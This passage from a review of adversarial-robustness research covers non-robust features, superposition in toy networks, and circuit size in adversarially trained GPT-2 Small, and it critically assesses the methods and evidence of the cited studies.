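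Ilyas and colleagues worked out how robust training changes a classifier for normally distributed data like these. The ordinary classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance σ², which gives weights of 1 and 20. Robust training against l2 changes leaves the means alone but replaces each variance with a larger one:

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

The number λ falls as the attack gets stronger. With λ = 10, the variances rise from 1 to 1.19 and from 0.01 to 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 1.46. The classifier still uses the fragile measurement, but relies on it much less. The angle between its gradient and the line joining the two class averages also falls from 76 degrees to 49. In this simple case, the same change in the weights makes the classifier more robust and its gradient more sensible.

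To find out whether real pictures contain useful but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only such features could help:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Make a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classifies the picture as a cat.
3. Label the picture "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

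When the new class was chosen at random, the network had 63.3% accuracy on the real test pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from traces of visible features in the changes. The stricter version always replaces a given class with the same wrong one, so a network relying on the visible object would learn the wrong answer for every class. The network still had 43.7% accuracy, which it can only have learned from the adversarial changes, so at least some of those changes contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the class.

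"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) also reports an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the training set to keep only the features that a robust network uses. For each picture, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until the robust network's last hidden layer gave the same values for both. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test pictures. When they rebuilt the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Part of an ordinary network's vulnerability therefore comes from the data rather than the training method.

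Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Getting explanations with both properties requires changing the network itself.

Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite examples that Nakkiran constructed without such features. A new network can't learn anything useful from these examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

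### How overlapping features let small changes add up

The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues concern which patterns a network uses, not how it stores them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, introduced a tiny network for studying storage. In the version that later researchers used, the input x is a list of 100 feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into 20 numbers and then tries to restore it:

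h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, the i-th column of W, in the 20-dimensional space of h. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to each other, but if the features are rarely active at the same time, training stores more than 20 of them in slightly overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

Overlap causes interference. The restored value of feature i is

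x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

and the sum in the middle comes entirely from other features. A negative bias bᵢ removes it as long as it is small.

Suppose feature 1 is absent, its direction has an overlap of 0.2 with each of the 99 others, and its bias is −0.3. On a normal input, three other features are active with a value of 0.4 each. They contribute 3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24, which the bias cancels, so the network correctly outputs zero for feature 1. If an attacker raises all 99 other values by 0.05, this adds 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, and the output for feature 1 becomes 0.24 + 0.99 − 0.3 = 0.93. If feature 1's direction were at right angles to the others, the same attack would have no effect on it.

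Goodfellow and colleagues had described the same kind of sum in 2014, but with many small changes to pixels rather than features. Superposition helps explain why the changes look like noise, because the attacker alters features that are related to the target only by sharing space with it.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks.

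### Changing overlap and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the question experimentally in both directions. They measured superposition by the number of features per dimension. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so this number is roughly the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of dimensions. They measured vulnerability with a one-step l2 attack whose size was 10% of the average length of the input.

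To vary superposition, 30 toy networks were trained on data whose features were active between 10% and 100% of the time. The rarer the features, the more of them the network stored and the easier it was to fool. With attacks designed for the toy model, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99, but vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. In that arrangement, an active feature pushes its partner below zero and the ReLU removes the effect, so vulnerability depends on more than the amount of overlap.

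The experiment also changed the test data, because each input contains fewer features when features are rarer. Gorton and Lewis argue that such inputs should make a network harder to fool, so the true effect of superposition would be even larger than the experiment showed.

Networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial versions of the same data were harder to fool than ordinary networks and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But robust networks were often harder to fool than their level of superposition would predict, so adversarial training must also improve robustness in some other way.

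Researchers don't know the true features of real networks, so they can't count them directly or set their number. Gorton and Lewis could therefore test only how robust training affects the number of features, not the reverse, and had to measure the effect indirectly. They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against input changes of l2 size 0, 1, 3 or 5, and fitted sparse autoencoders to four layers of each. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's values by adding up a few directions from a large learned collection. With 8, 16 or 32 directions per input, the approximation was consistently better for the more robust networks.

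Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. One possible alternative is that robust training concentrates most of the variation in a layer along fewer directions, which would make the layer's values easier to approximate whether or not the features overlap less.

Attacks also activated more of the learned directions. In the last of the four layers, the average number of active directions rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. This fits the idea that strong attacks work through many interfering features, but it would also happen if attacks produced unusual values that the autoencoder had not learned to represent with few directions.

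Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. The toy experiments support the claim that it is a cause, but only for toy networks. For real networks, the evidence shows at most that robust training reduces superposition, which could be a side effect of the training rather than the reason the network becomes more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to overlapping features, using toy models and public datasets.

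If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, making a network robust unavoidably reduces how much it can represent, because superposition lets a small network behave like a larger one. This would be one more reason why robustness and accuracy conflict.

### When adversarial training adds features

A few months later, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reported that adversarial training sometimes has the opposite effect. They also started from a sparse autoencoder, but instead of its error they measured how evenly a layer uses the features it finds. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

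F = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

and dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the level of superposition. The exponent is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the shares are. For example, four features with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If one has a share of 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as only 2.56, because the layer hardly uses three of them. In a layer of two neurons, the level of superposition would be 2 in the first case and 1.28 in the second. In toy networks, where one can read the correct value from the weights, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

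Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of many sizes with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using between two and ten of the classes. The effect depended on how hard the task was for the network:

- With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, to as much as twice the original number.
- With ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by up to 60%.
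- The smallest one-layer networks, with 8 units or filters, lost features on every task. The largest, with 512 units or 64 filters, gained them even with ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers had up to four times as many as before. At a quarter of the normal width, the increase in the late layers disappeared.

Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one already short of capacity has to drop some. They do not explain several results, such as why moderate adversarial training added features in some networks and stronger training removed them.

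These results rule out the claim that adversarial training always reduces the number of features, but they are less decisive about superposition. Under Bereska and colleagues' definition, features have to overlap only when a layer has more effective features than neurons. If the number of features in a wide layer doubles from a tenth of the number of neurons to a fifth, the features still don't need to overlap. The paper's main comparisons give the number of features relative to an ordinary network, which doesn't show whether a layer has more features than neurons.

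The disagreement with Gorton and Lewis may also be smaller than it looks. A ResNet-18 is small for ImageNet's thousand classes, so Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to remove features there. The two groups also measured different things. A layer could use more features, which counts as more superposition by one measure, even as a sparse autoencoder approximates the layer more accurately.

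Bereska and colleagues point out that if robust networks look more interpretable only because they have fewer features, the benefit should disappear on easy tasks, where robust training increases the number of features. Robust training may instead replace features that people can't understand with ones they can, whatever happens to the number. Nobody has tested which explanation is right. Bereska and colleagues did not measure interpretability, and they describe the link between robustness and superposition as a correlation whose cause is not yet known.

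### Does robust training drop the fragile features?

The work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that if adversarial training does remove features, it removes those that are predictive but easy to disturb. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training causes the network to drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore reduces superposition.

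In the main experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and made 70 features fragile by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 fragile features at all four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, 0.88 and 0.90, the ordinary network kept all 100 features.

The match is perfect, but the set-up almost guarantees it. The attack can change the input by an l2 distance of up to 10% of the average input length. At a sparsity of 0.9, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value between 5.4 and 6, so the average length is about 9.4 and the attack radius is about 0.94. A fragile feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or create one with about a fifth of the available distance. Storing a fragile feature also reduces the error very little. Leaving it out adds at most 0.2² = 0.04 to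 the squared error, compared with about 30 for a strong feature. It would therefore be surprising if adversarial training kept the fragile features.

These features are also fragile in a somewhat different sense from the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which predict the class of a picture. The toy network has no classes to predict, and these features are fragile only because their values are small. Elimadi acknowledges that this is an approximation.

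The experiment in which all features had the same strength is more informative. Adversarially trained networks still dropped more features than ordinary networks did. But Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from the range where this happens consistently. At low sparsity both kinds of network drop most features, and at very high sparsity both keep all of them.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the kept ones did. But the printed formula uses WWᵀ, a 20×20 matrix that compares the hidden dimensions with each other, and comparing the 100 features would require WᵀW. This may be only a misprint, since the surrounding text refers to features, but it makes the interference results hard to rely on.

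### Smaller circuits in a language model

Having fewer features doesn't necessarily make a network's mechanism easier to follow, because the remaining features could still interact in complicated ways. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured the mechanism more directly in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

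Elimadi trained seven copies of the public version, one normally and six adversarially, all on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words). A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the attack used ten PGD steps to change the lists of numbers that represent the words in the model. For the main comparison, Elimadi chose the most robust of the copies that passed a check for gradient masking. The attack raised this copy's loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the normally trained copy.

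The main task was to identify an indirect object. After "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should predict "Anna". Both copies were correct more than 99% of the time, so differences in their mechanisms can't be due to unequal ability on this task.

The robust copy looked simpler by several measures. A sparse autoencoder approximated its values at one layer with 2.65% less error. On the prompts for this task, 1,196 of the autoencoder's features were active, 26% fewer than the 1,612 for the ordinary copy. The variation in its layers was also concentrated in fewer directions. Elimadi presents this concentration as confirmation that doesn't depend on the autoencoder, but it is also the alternative explanation for the lower error that Gorton and Lewis found in image networks.

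To find the circuit, Elimadi treated the model as a graph of 156 components with 32,491 connections, or edges, between them. A gradient-based estimate ranked the edges by their importance for the task. The program then kept the top k edges as they were and gave all the others the values they would have if the two names in the prompt were swapped. The faithfulness of the circuit is

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(swapped)) / (Y(intact) − Y(swapped))

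where Y is the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the intact model and 0 if it does no better than with every edge swapped.

| Edges kept | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Elimadi defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of edges in the table that reaches a given faithfulness. For 90%, the robust copy needs 1,000 edges and the ordinary copy needs 4,000. For 95%, they need 2,000 and 16,000. But for 85% and 80%, both need 1,000, and for 70%, the robust copy needs 1,000 while the ordinary copy needs only 512.

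The fourfold difference at 90% depends on small differences in faithfulness. With 1,000 edges, the robust copy reaches 0.91 and the ordinary copy 0.87, and the ordinary copy just misses 90% with 2,000. The eightfold difference at 95% is better supported, because the ordinary copy stays near 0.9 from 1,000 edges to 8,000. But the first number of edges that reaches 95% is an unstable measure, since the robust copy reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges and falls back to 0.92 with 4,000. The circuits come from a single set of 200 prompts, and Elimadi did not repeat the measurement with others to see how much it varies.

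Repetitions with other models make chance a less likely explanation. All six adversarially trained copies needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. But all six were compared with the same ordinary copy, so if that copy had an unusually large circuit, all six results would be misleading. A separate pair of models trained on different text is therefore more valuable evidence. In that pair, the robust model needed 1,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while the ordinary model needed 4,000 and 8,000. The robust model also needed fewer edges at 70%, 512 compared with 1,000, whereas in the main comparison it needed more.

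Robust training also made the model worse at the Greater-Than task, in which it reads the year something began and has to complete the end year so that it is later than the start. The score, which is the probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, was 0.671 for the ordinary copy and 0.442 for the robust one, and it fell steadily as the copies became more robust. The robust copy again had fewer active features (360 compared with 563) and a smaller circuit at 95%, but this may be because it was doing less of the task. Elimadi therefore doesn't count this task as evidence for the main claim.

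This is the most direct evidence so far that robust training can simplify a mechanism, but it comes from one small language model and one task on which the copies were equally good. A circuit of 1,000 edges is also far too large to understand at a glance, and Elimadi did not test whether it is easier to work out what the edges do in the robust copy. Both of Elimadi's papers are single-author preprints, so other researchers need to confirm the results.

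### Nobody has looked inside the penalised networks

Engstrom and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis, Bereska and colleagues, and Elimadi all made their networks robust through adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks. None of them examined the internal features or circuits of a network trained with a penalty that doesn't use attacks. Elimadi's review places Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty among studies that measure interpretability by sensitivity, attribution or the quality of representations, not by how the network's mechanism is organised.

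There is some theoretical reason to expect a similar effect, at least in the toy network. Without the ReLU, its Jacobian is WᵀW, so the Jacobian penalty is

‖WᵀW‖_F² = Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖⁴ + Σ over i ≠ j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The second sum is the total squared overlap between features. If each feature's direction has length 1, storing 20 features at right angles gives a penalty of 20, or 1 per feature. Storing all 100 in the same 20 dimensions gives at least 500, or 5 per feature, because the overlaps add at least 400. The penalty therefore discourages superposition even without an attack. The ReLU weakens this effect by blocking some of the interference.

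A classifier is different because it doesn't have to restore its features. Two classifiers can have identical input gradients even if only one has overlapping features, so a penalty on those gradients need not reduce superposition. The same is true of adversarial training, whose loss also depends only on the outputs. Both methods affect a classifier's internal features only indirectly, and their effects could differ even if they produce equally clear saliency maps.

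The penalised and adversarially trained Swin Transformers of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues would make a good test because they are otherwise very similar. Fitting sparse autoencoders to both, and to the ordinary network they started from, would show whether the penalty changes the internal features as adversarial training does.
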